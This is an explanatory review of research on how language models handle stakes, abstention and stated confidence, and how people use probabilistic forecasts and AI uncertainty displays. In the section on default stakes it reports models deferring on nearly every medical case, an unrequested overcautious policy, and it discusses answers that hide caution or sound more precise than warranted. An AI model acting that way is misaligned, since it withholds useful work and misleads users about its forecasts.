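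A model has to notice that it lacks information about the stakes before it can ask a good question or write a good condition. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. In one example, a college must decide whether to give a struggling student academic support, and the model needs to know the cost of unnecessary support and the cost of failing to prevent a dropout. In half the items, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how long the intervention takes. When answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11% to 43% of items. Reasoning step by step or seeing a worked example helped the larger models, though none exceeded 87%. Fine-tuning on such cases raised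 the figure to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to between 93% and 99.7% for the others, so the skill seems fairly easy to teach.

### Do models act on the stakes they are told?

Learning the user's stakes helps only if the model uses them. Several researchers have tested whether models do this by telling them a scoring rule and letting them abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), or about 99% for a penalty of 100.

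*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three sets of questions, from school mathematics to the very hard expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The models stated their confidence and could abstain, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0 to 100 points. Their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, but only 26% of its decisions matched what its confidence implied.

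The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled to allow for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for abstaining every time. The stated confidence was too high as well as poorly used, so a better decision rule could fix only part of the problem.

A high abstention rate does not show that a model is responding to the stakes either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the required probability of being right (the threshold) from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon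 also told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier test did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

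The reward for abstaining can have more effect than the penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini the payoffs for questions about obscure facts, then made it guess whenever it had abstained. The guesses showed which abstentions had prevented errors.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
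| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Increasing the penalty for errors a hundredfold had almost no effect. The same increase in the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right, even though each answer could earn at most 1 point and abstaining earned 40. The model seems to have used the payoffs as a general hint about how cautious to be, without calculating whether answering or abstaining would earn more.

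Assistants probably guess partly because of how developers grade them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests that score only accuracy reward unwarranted guessing, because a guess might be marked correct but an abstention never is. Developers can instead state risk thresholds to models during training.

Models also perform poorly when they cannot abstain. Yamin and colleagues told their six small models how heavily to weigh each type of error, then asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. The error weights also shifted the probabilities in direct replies by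 around 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence had not changed. This is a reason for an assistant to settle its forecast before it considers the stakes. Otherwise, a borrower who mentions the expensive top-up loan might get different odds as well as a different recommendation.

### Ordering stock

In what management researchers call the newsvendor problem, a retailer must choose how much to stock. The formula for the borrower's loan also gives the best order, with the profit lost on a missed sale as the cost of a shortfall and the loss on an unsold item as the cost of an overshoot. People tend to start from average demand and adjust too little, so they order too few items when the profit margin is high and too many when it is low.

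Many models have the same tendency. In *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), five models placed 20 rounds of orders, and only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite overcame it. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. GPT-4 deviated from the best order by up to 70% more than people do, while GPT-4o came close to it. The biases persisted even when the prompt included the formula.

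Other results are more favourable. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), the models' orders clustered near the theoretical optimum and responded to explicit statements about risk. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) compared search methods that models devised for a newsvendor selling a liquid. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini used the known formula to guide their search, while GPT-4o failed to find a reasonable solution. GPT-4o's contrasting results suggest that performance depends heavily on how researchers pose the problem. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the arithmetic is probably no longer the main obstacle when a prompt states both the costs and the distribution, though chat users rarely supply either.

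Adjusting too little also does fairly little harm. If an assistant started from the mean renovation cost, $22,700, and moved only halfway to the borrower's best answer, it would say $26,600. The borrower's expected loss would be only 4% higher than with the best answer, because losses change slowly near it.

### The stakes a model assumes by default

A model that isn't told the stakes still acts as if it had been given some. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated these implied stakes for Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. In four medical tasks, the models gave the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers calculated which relative penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral best explained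 the choices.

These estimated costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. The costs the models stated when asked accounted for only 24% to 58%, and often exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, a very cautious policy that nobody had requested.

Telling the models which costs to use helped, but unevenly. The estimated costs usually moved in the right direction, though sometimes too little or too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and in 25% with minimal effort. Adding an explicit probability to the prompt made decisions more consistent, and the estimated costs then explained 85% to 100% of them. It also made the models less likely to defer, so even a prompt about the facts changed the trade-off they seemed to be making.

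### Hidden caution

These results support an objection to making an answer more cautious without telling the user. An assistant that replies "about $30,500" has decided that running short is much worse than borrowing too much, but the reply looks like a forecast, so the landlord would wrongly conclude that the job will probably go over budget.

Even the borrower can end up worse off if they mistake $30,500 for a typical cost. If they add their usual 50% margin, they will borrow about $45,700, which raises their expected loss by 37%. That is about as bad as borrowing $20,000 with no margin. The borrower could ask the assistant how much caution it had included, but a model's account of its own trade-offs may be wrong, as it was in the medical tasks.

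The main reply to this objection is that some users want a decision rather than a forecast. A user who asks "How much should I borrow?" and gets a list of quantiles still has to choose an amount, which is the hardest part. But any recommendation requires a judgement about stakes. Even recommending the median assumes that borrowing a dollar too little is as bad as borrowing a dollar too much, which is rarely true of loans.

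This reply justifies using a cautious figure but not hiding the caution. The assistant could write, "Borrow about $30,500. That has an 80% chance of covering the job, and it assumes that running short would cost you about four times as much per dollar as borrowing too much." The borrower gets a decision, and the saver can see that the figure is meant for someone else. A developer can have the assistant calculate the 80% quantile from its forecast with a separate tool, so that the figure matches the stated assumption. The explanation can still get lost if the borrower copies only "$30,500" into a message to the builder, who may take it for the expected price.

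## Do people decide better with forecasts that show uncertainty?

A borrower who gets three quantiles can plan a loan almost as well as one who has the whole distribution, but only by interpolating between the quantiles, which few people would do. Psychologists and designers have tested how people use forecasts that show uncertainty, mostly with weather reports, bus times and predictions about sport.

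### Salting roads

Weather services have long faced the same problem as AI assistants, because the same forecast reaches people with very different stakes. Ripberger and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, reviewed the research on how people respond to forecasts and warnings that include probabilities. They conclude that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that people then generally make better decisions.

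*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and Jared LeClerc. Participants decided whether to spend part of a virtual budget on salting the roads before a cold night. They paid a penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. Some participants saw only the predicted overnight low, while others saw the probability that the temperature would drop below 32°F. Those who saw the probability made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more.

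*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypothetical version of the road-salting task that shows why the probability helps. Salting loses 10 points if the night turns out mild, and not salting loses 100 points if the roads freeze, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 10%. The predicted low is 5°C every night, but the standard deviation varies from 2 to 5 degrees, so the chance of freezing varies from 0.6% to 15.9%. Someone who sees only the predicted low does best never to salt, and loses 7.96 points a night on average. Someone who also sees the standard deviation salts on the less certain nights and loses 5.69 points, or 29% less.

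Probabilities may also protect trust when a forecast seems to fail. According to PreventionWeb, a University of Washington experiment found that false alarms make people less willing to follow later weather warnings, and that warnings work best when they include a probability. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) suggests that probabilities help because a forecast may seem more correct if the outcome falls within the predicted range. A homeowner who gets a $28,000 bill after an assistant estimated "about $20,000" will probably think the assistant was wrong, but has less reason to if it also gave a range of $10,500 to $38,000.

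But people can misread a range. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an error that Sonia Savelli and Joslyn studied. A forecast gives an interval for the day's high temperature, and the reader takes the lower end for the night-time low, probably because weather reports usually give a high and a low. A homeowner could make a similar mistake with "$10,500 to $38,000" by taking the lower figure as the price with basic materials and the upper one as the price with expensive ones. They might then choose cheap tiles and expect a bill near $10,500. An assistant can reduce this risk by writing that both figures are for the same work with the same materials.

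### Catching a bus

Fernandes and colleagues tested how different displays affect decisions by analysing the choices of 408 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant made up to 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop, using a phone display modelled on a real transit app. The bus arrival times came from a statistical model of buses in Seattle. After each decision, participants learned whether they had caught the bus and how many coins they had earned.

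In one of three scenarios, participants were watching television before going to brunch with friends. They earned 8 coins for each minute of television and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. Staying at home for one more minute gained 22 coins, 8 from television and 14 from a shorter wait. If missing the bus meant half an hour less at brunch and half an hour more at the stop, it cost about 840 coins. A participant should therefore have left home once the chance of the bus arriving in the next minute reached about 22/840, or 2.6%. The chance of catching the bus at that moment differed from bus to bus, so always aiming for, say, a 90% chance wouldn't have been the best policy.

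The control group saw only the most likely arrival time. The other groups saw one of nine displays of uncertainty, including three in words, an interval plot, a probability curve, a cumulative curve (which showed the chance of still catching the bus at each minute) and two quantile dotplots. A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as stacked dots of equal probability. With 50 dots, each represents a 2% chance, so three dots to the left of a rider's planned arrival time mean a 6% chance of missing the bus.

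The researchers scored each choice by its expected payoff as a share of the best possible expected payoff, so luck with bus arrival times did not affect the score. People shown the 50-dot plot reached 97% of the optimum (95% interval: 95% to 98%), which was 5 percentage points above the control group (2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 points lower than in the control group. People shown the cumulative curve did nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public finds such curves confusing.

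It was hard to score badly, so a score of 97% is less impressive than it sounds. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always arrived at the same well-chosen minute would get 92%, 90% or 96% of the optimum, depending on the scenario. Perfect use of the display could therefore add only 4 to 10 points, which makes a gain of 5 points relatively large.

### Uncertainty in a sentence

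Chat assistants mostly reply in text, so the text versions are the closest to their usual replies. Each gave the probability that the bus would arrive at or after a stated time, such as an 85% chance that it would come in eight minutes or more. The probability was 60% for one group, 85% for another, and 99% for a third.

The table compares these versions with the 50-dot plot and the control. The middle column is from Wu and colleagues, who calculated how much of the forecast's value each display would lose even with a perfect reader. The last column ranks the ten displays by the average score that Fernandes and colleagues estimated for the final decision.

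| Display | Value lost by a perfect reader | Rank in the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50-dot plot | None | 1st |
| Text, 99% | 5% to 7% | 4th |
| Text, 60% | 1% to 2% | 5th |
| Text, 85% | 1% to 2% | 10th |
| Most likely time only | None | 9th |

(A perfect reader loses nothing with a single time because every forecast in the experiment had a different one. Someone who knew the full set of forecasts could work out the whole distribution from it, which no real rider could do.)

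People who read the 60% or 99% sentence did almost as well as those who saw a 20-dot plot, but people who read the 85% sentence hardly improved with practice and ended up no better than the control group. A perfect reader would have done better with the 85% sentence than with the 99% sentence, so missing information doesn't explain the result. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may treat both 85% and 99% as a "high chance", and so become overconfident with the 85% sentence. The low probability in the 60% sentence may have made readers more careful.

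The ranking of the displays is uncertain, though. With ten displays and 408 people, each group had only about 40 members. When Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data using all trials instead of just the last one, the 60% sentence came first in two scenarios and the 85% sentence came first in the third. The 50-dot plot came fourth in two scenarios and eighth in the other. Wu and colleagues also could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly, though they came within 100 coins. Perfect use of the display was worth only 69 to 93 coins per decision, so a discrepancy of that size could easily change the order. The experiment is better evidence that uncertainty displays can help than that any one display is best.

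The choice of probability could matter for a renovation if the assistant gives the borrower a one-sentence answer and the borrower plans for the figure in it.

| Sentence | Borrower's extra expected loss |
|---|---|
| "There is a 60% chance that it costs $22,700 or less." | 19% |
| "There is an 85% chance that it costs $33,600 or less." | 2% |
| "There is a 99% chance that it costs $64,000 or less." | 123% |

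All three sentences are true, but the second is far more useful to the borrower because it happens to be close to the 80% quantile. An assistant that doesn't know the stakes could give several quantiles. But each text display in the bus experiment gave at most one probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would use a sentence with three quantiles as well as they used the dots.

Replacing the numbers with words would make the reply shorter but less clear. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), who worked with the German weather service, point out in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* that people interpret words like "likely" differently, and that the interpretation also depends on how common and severe the event is. Even with agreed meanings, one warning level would not suit everyone. In a survey they cite, about 30% of German emergency managers said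 they would start preparing for a storm at a probability of 50%, and about 35% said 70%. A numerical probability lets each manager apply their own threshold.

Even with good numbers, people can have trouble choosing an action. Wu and colleagues separated two reasons why riders lost coins. Some riders failed to distinguish one bus forecast from another, while others noticed the difference but chose a poor time. If riders who chose to arrive in eight minutes would have done better in six, their choices still contained information about the bus, but they used it badly. With most displays, riders' choices reflected more than 60% of the useful information, and in the brunch scenario more than 80%. Choosing a poor time was a large source of loss, especially for people who saw intervals. This supports including a recommended figure for stated stakes alongside the forecast, because riders had difficulty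 getting from a forecast to a good choice.

### A number with a range

A forecast such as "about $20,000, with an 80% chance of falling between $10,500 and $38,000" gives the user a central number and a range, but people may use only the number.

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested this with 622 Mechanical Turk workers, who each managed an imaginary sports team. Without a new player, the team had a 50% chance of winning an award worth $3.17 million. Hiring the player would cost $1 million, so it was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of winning above 0.5 + 1/3.17, or about 81.5%. Participants saw the team's predicted scores with and without the player, as intervals, probability curves, 20-dot plots or animations. Each participant made half of their decisions with the means marked on the chart and half without.

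When the scores varied little, the average participant became willing to hire once the chance of winning reached about 82% without the means and 84% with them. When the scores varied a lot, those thresholds were about 72% without the means and 70% with them. In both cases, adding the means moved the average participant further from 81.5%.

The participants' descriptions of their methods suggest a reason. Of the 442 who gave informative descriptions, 62% said they judged the distance between the two sets of scores and didn't mention how widely each was spread. Marking the means draws attention to that distance. Because all the charts had the same scale, the two distributions looked close together when the scores varied little, even if the player would make a big difference, so people hired too rarely. When the scores varied a lot, the distributions looked far apart, and people hired too readily.

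A homeowner could make the same mistake with text. Suppose one job has a median cost of $20,000 and a separate job has a median of $23,000. If both have a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5, as in the renovation example, the second has only a 58% chance of costing more than the first. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is 84%. A homeowner who looks only at the $3,000 gap would treat the two cases alike.

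But this is weak evidence for leaving out the central number. The average effects were only about 2 percentage points, and most differences for individual displays were too uncertain to rely on. Marking the mean on intervals clearly made decisions worse when scores varied a lot, and this case is the closest match to giving a number with a wide range. Marking the mean on dotplots clearly improved decisions when scores varied little. Wu and colleagues found that adding the means hardly changed participants' expected payoffs, and in the pilot for the bus experiment, people did about as well with the most likely arrival time marked as without it.

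Kale and colleagues also used symmetric distributions, in which the mean is the midpoint of the interval, so marking it gave participants no new information. For a skewed cost like the renovation's, a user who took the midpoint as the estimate would guess too high, so the assistant should usually include the central number. But it can't assume that the user will take the range into account. Stating the 46% chance of exceeding the budget would be safer than hoping the landlord infers it from the range.

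The landlord's decision may also be easier than the borrower's. Wu and colleagues found that people deciding whether to hire the player did nearly as well as the information they had taken in allowed. In the bus experiment, people had to choose a number of minutes and often used their information badly. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that choosing between two options is easier than picking the best point on a scale.

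### Whether people accept uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure". They did not mind advisors who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice expressed uncertainty.

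So an assistant can safely write "$10,500 to $38,000, with 80% probability", but "I'm really not sure" may make it slightly less credible without giving the user anything to act on. Vague doubts can still change decisions. Padilla and colleagues had participants use forecasts of overnight lows in a task based on sending aid to alpaca farmers in Peru. Participants became more cautious when the forecast was more spread out, and also when the forecaster expressed low confidence. The researchers recommend giving both kinds of information. But if the assistant has already widened its range to allow for its own ignorance, adding that it has low confidence could lead the user to allow for that ignorance twice.

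Gaertig and Simmons later examined whether people follow uncertain advice, not just tolerate it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 participants predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences. They made their own prediction and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human advisor, with or without an interval around it. In most of the studies, they then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the one they had been shown for a bonus.

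The interval made people follow the advice more often in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The difference was usually small, around 3 percentage points. In the largest sports study, for example, participants chose the model's guess 30.4% of the time without the interval and 33.1% with it. Most people kept their own predictions either way, although the model's were more accurate on average. Persuading people to use good advice at all may matter more than how the advisor words it.

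The interval also let people check their own guesses. In the study about other people's preferences, participants whose guess was outside the advisor's 95% interval chose the advice 46% of the time when they saw the interval and 36% when they didn't. For those whose guess was inside it, the figures were 28% and 32%. In the COVID-19 study, seeing the interval also made people give the advice less weight if their guess was inside it.

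This is useful only if the interval is about the right width. A homeowner whose own guess was $32,000 might abandon it on seeing an overconfident range of $13,600 to $29,400, even though the guess is plausible and close to the borrower's best figure. In one of the baseball studies, the interval increased people's use of random advice about as much as their use of good advice. People followed the good advice more often overall, but they treated the interval as a small reason to trust the advisor even though it was no sign of quality.

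An older finding seems to contradict these results. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster reported that people often prefer a narrow range that misses the true value to a much wider one that contains it. Their explanation is that people want an estimate to be informative as well as accurate. If the renovation costs $31,000, many people would think "$26,000 to $30,000" was a better estimate than "$8,000 to $80,000", although only the second contains the cost. This preference is reasonable, because the narrow range was close and the wide one would have been little help in planning a loan. But a user who favours narrow ranges before knowing the cost may be rewarding overconfidence. Gaertig and Simmons cite other research in which people favoured advisors who gave more precise estimates, and preferred overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones when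 they could not easily check the advisors' accuracy.

The findings are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a best guess with the same guess plus a reasonable interval. They found no difference between 75% and 95% intervals, but the two were fairly similar. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 75% intervals extended 5 or 6 points either side of the guess, and the 95% intervals extended 7 to 10. The upper end of the renovation's 80% range is 3.6 times the lower end. People who generally welcome intervals may still dislike one that wide, especially if a rival assistant offers a narrower one. This gives developers a commercial reason to make their models sound more precise than they are, and users who renovate once have little chance of noticing.

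### Small payments and large bills

The experiments paid people for good decisions, which makes the results more credible than answers to hypothetical questions, but the sums were small. Participants in the bus experiment earned $1.25 plus a bonus of about $1 to $2.40. According to Wu and colleagues, perfect use of the display would have added only 4 to 29 cents to a participant's total pay, compared with always arriving at the same well-chosen minute. Some participants may have thought the extra money wasn't worth the effort. If so, the displays could help more when the stakes are higher.

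Other features of the experiments probably made the displays seem more useful than they would be for a renovation. Participants knew exactly what each minute was worth, whereas few borrowers know how much worse it would be to borrow too little than too much. Participants also saw the result of every choice, and average scores with the 50-dot plot rose by about 5 points during the experiment. A homeowner makes one decision and learns the result months later. People who ask an assistant for many small estimates, such as travel times, are more like the participants if they notice how the estimates turn out.

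High stakes can also change what people want. Gaertig and Simmons note that people facing medical decisions may tolerate uncertainty less and prefer an expert who adds a clear recommendation to the forecast. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that riders who know the odds and still miss the bus may feel partly to blame. A borrower who chose $20,000 after reading that it had an even chance of being too little might feel worse than one who trusted a single number, even though the first borrower had better information.

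Field evidence is harder to get. The German weather service gave probabilities to emergency managers, road workers and electricity grid operators, including some who had said they preferred a single forecast. Fundel and colleagues argue that people need to use probabilistic forecasts in their own work before they can appreciate them. They also found that emergency managers often have to wait for an official warning before they act, an obstacle that laboratory tasks leave out. A borrower could be in a similar position if the bank's form has space for only one number.

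### People who have trouble with numbers

An average improvement can hide people who gain nothing or do worse. In the bus experiment, the best displays seem to have also helped weaker performers. In Fernandes and colleagues' model, by the last decision, more than 95% of choices made with the 50-dot plot were above 80% of the optimum. With the interval plot, the 85% sentence or the single time, some choices were still likely to fall below 70% of the optimum. These results compare good and bad decisions, not people with different levels of numerical skill.

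The samples may also leave out many of the people who would struggle most. Fernandes and colleagues recruited only experienced workers with a 99.9% approval rate. Kale and colleagues recruited 879 people and excluded 236 (27%) for failing at least one of two questions meant to be very easy. Some of these people were probably not paying attention, but others may not have understood the charts, and assistants have to serve both groups.

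van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviewed the research on telling people about gaps in current knowledge. They found some evidence that this does not necessarily put people off, but the research was limited and the effects varied with the person and the format. They list numeracy among the characteristics of an audience that may matter. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, treats it as an open question whether everyone can benefit equally from probabilistic weather forecasts. There are also gaps in who has been studied. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, looked at existing reviews of risk communication and found that most concerned health, with a bias towards studies from North America and Europe.

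Education alone does not solve the problem. Padilla and colleagues describe a study that gave 1,000 gynaecologists the accuracy of a breast cancer test and the share of women who have the disease, then asked about a patient's chance of having it. Only 210 answered correctly. After the doctors learned to restate the percentages as counts, such as 1 woman in 100, 870 did. That problem required combining several probabilities, which is harder than reading a single forecast, but an assistant can easily make the same change in wording. It could tell the landlord that "about 46 out of 100 jobs like this would cost more than $21,000".

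*Tailoring Probabilistic Information to Community Needs*, a forecasters' guide from NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency, warns that too much probabilistic information can overwhelm people. Five quantiles would help some borrowers a little more than three, but others might stop reading and use the first number they saw. An assistant can give the most useful figure and its probability in the first sentence, then the remaining quantiles for readers who want them.

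## Do people use an AI assistant's stated uncertainty well?

In most of those experiments, the forecasts came from weather services, statistical models or human advisors. A chat assistant answers fluently on almost any subject, often for people with no other source to compare it with. Stating its uncertainty can affect how much people trust the system, which researchers measure with questionnaires; how far they rely on a particular answer, measured by whether they adopt or check it; and how good their decisions are, measured by whether they end up right or better off. One of these often changes without the others.

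### "I'm not sure, but..."

Two earlier experiments tested hedges in ordinary language. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people on Mechanical Turk eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. In two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

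First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct answers from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future than people who saw no hedges (2.9 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), but rated its competence and honesty about as highly.

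The improvement came from the questions that the AI got wrong. People who saw first-person hedges answered 48% of these correctly, while people who saw no hedges answered 33% correctly. But the group without AI answered 65% of them correctly, and 74% of all questions. Nearly everyone in that group searched the internet, but few people who saw an AI answer did.

Because the hedges were random, they gave no information about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (76% and 74%). The hedges seem to have made people warier of the system in general, which helps when it is wrong half the time. Random hedging could do harm with a more accurate system. In the impersonal group, people were 12 points less accurate on hedged answers when the AI was right and 15 points more accurate when it was wrong. If people reacted the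 same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, a random hedge would lower their accuracy by about 9 points.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined hedges that match the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

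People who read GPT-3.5's default explanations misjudged its accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, mostly by overestimating it. The model's own probabilities were off by 10 points. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% for the model's probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

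The researchers then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants saw all three kinds regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched it. In those ratings, the average error for GPT-3.5 fell to 15 points and people rated the right answer higher 69% of the time. These figures look better than they should because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to give good results on the same data. But results averaged over all possible cut-offs were still better than those with default explanations.

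Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They knew too little to find a better option when they doubted the AI's. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time on the same questions. The experiment did not let them decline or pay for a check, though doubtful users often need those options. A homeowner who learns that an estimate is shaky can get another quote without knowing the right price.

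### Warnings, and uncertainty about parts of an answer

Chat products usually carry a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings help people who look up health information. They assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards describing the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and health-specific cards lowered it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on an AI, though confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who disliked analytical thinking. The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and a general warning cannot show people which answers to doubt.

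A long answer can be reliable in one part and doubtful in another. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight medical questions and showed them AI answers, four of which were right. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar showing uncertainty for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it, and a fourth saw red shading on each word.

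| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| For each claim | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading each word by its probability made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth, since it can be low just because the model could have phrased the point in several ways.

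People who saw the AI's uncertainty about each claim checked its answers less often. They opened its links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their final answers. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If the model was overconfident, as they note such models often are, the diagram would be a poor substitute for checking. The displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers obtained the percentages, so the level of detail may not explain all of these differences.

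### Probabilities or explanations

Users can use a probability to judge how much to doubt an answer, and an explanation to check the reasons for it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each of 80 people answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six.

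| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

People who saw probabilities scored no higher than people who saw only the answer, and lower than the 60% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. The AI's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, perhaps because a careful reader could test reasoning that was written out.

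The result was different in a separate experiment, in which 100 people solved visual puzzles. The group without AI got 25% right, and the groups with AI got between 54% and 61%. People shown the AI's probabilities scored highest and corrected more of its errors than people shown its explanations (38% against 16%), but the differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant. Each group in both experiments had only 20 people, so the experiments could easily have missed small effects.

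The puzzle data also suggest that people could have made better use of the probabilities. The researchers applied a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its leading option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule scored 70%, compared with 61% for the same participants deciding for themselves. Because the researchers worked out the rule after the experiment, it may do less well on new puzzles.

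For a renovation, these results favour adding an itemised breakdown to the range, because a homeowner can notice that an estimate leaves out the new wiring but can't check a stated confidence of 80%.

### Advice without a probability

Many AI systems give only a verdict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond when they don't know how such a verdict was produced. In each of 160 rounds, 377 participants looked at a photograph and estimated the probability that the person in it was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. A proper scoring rule determined their bonuses. About half of the participants were also told how the AI was trained and how often it was right.

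Standard probability theory predicts the largest changes for people who start out undecided. Suppose the AI gives the right label 80% of the time for both age groups. After the label "more likely over 21", someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, a rise of 30 points, while someone who started at 5% should rise by only about 12 points, to 17%. On average, participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted a strong belief, less when they were undecided, and hardly at all when it confirmed what they already thought. People who knew the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern.

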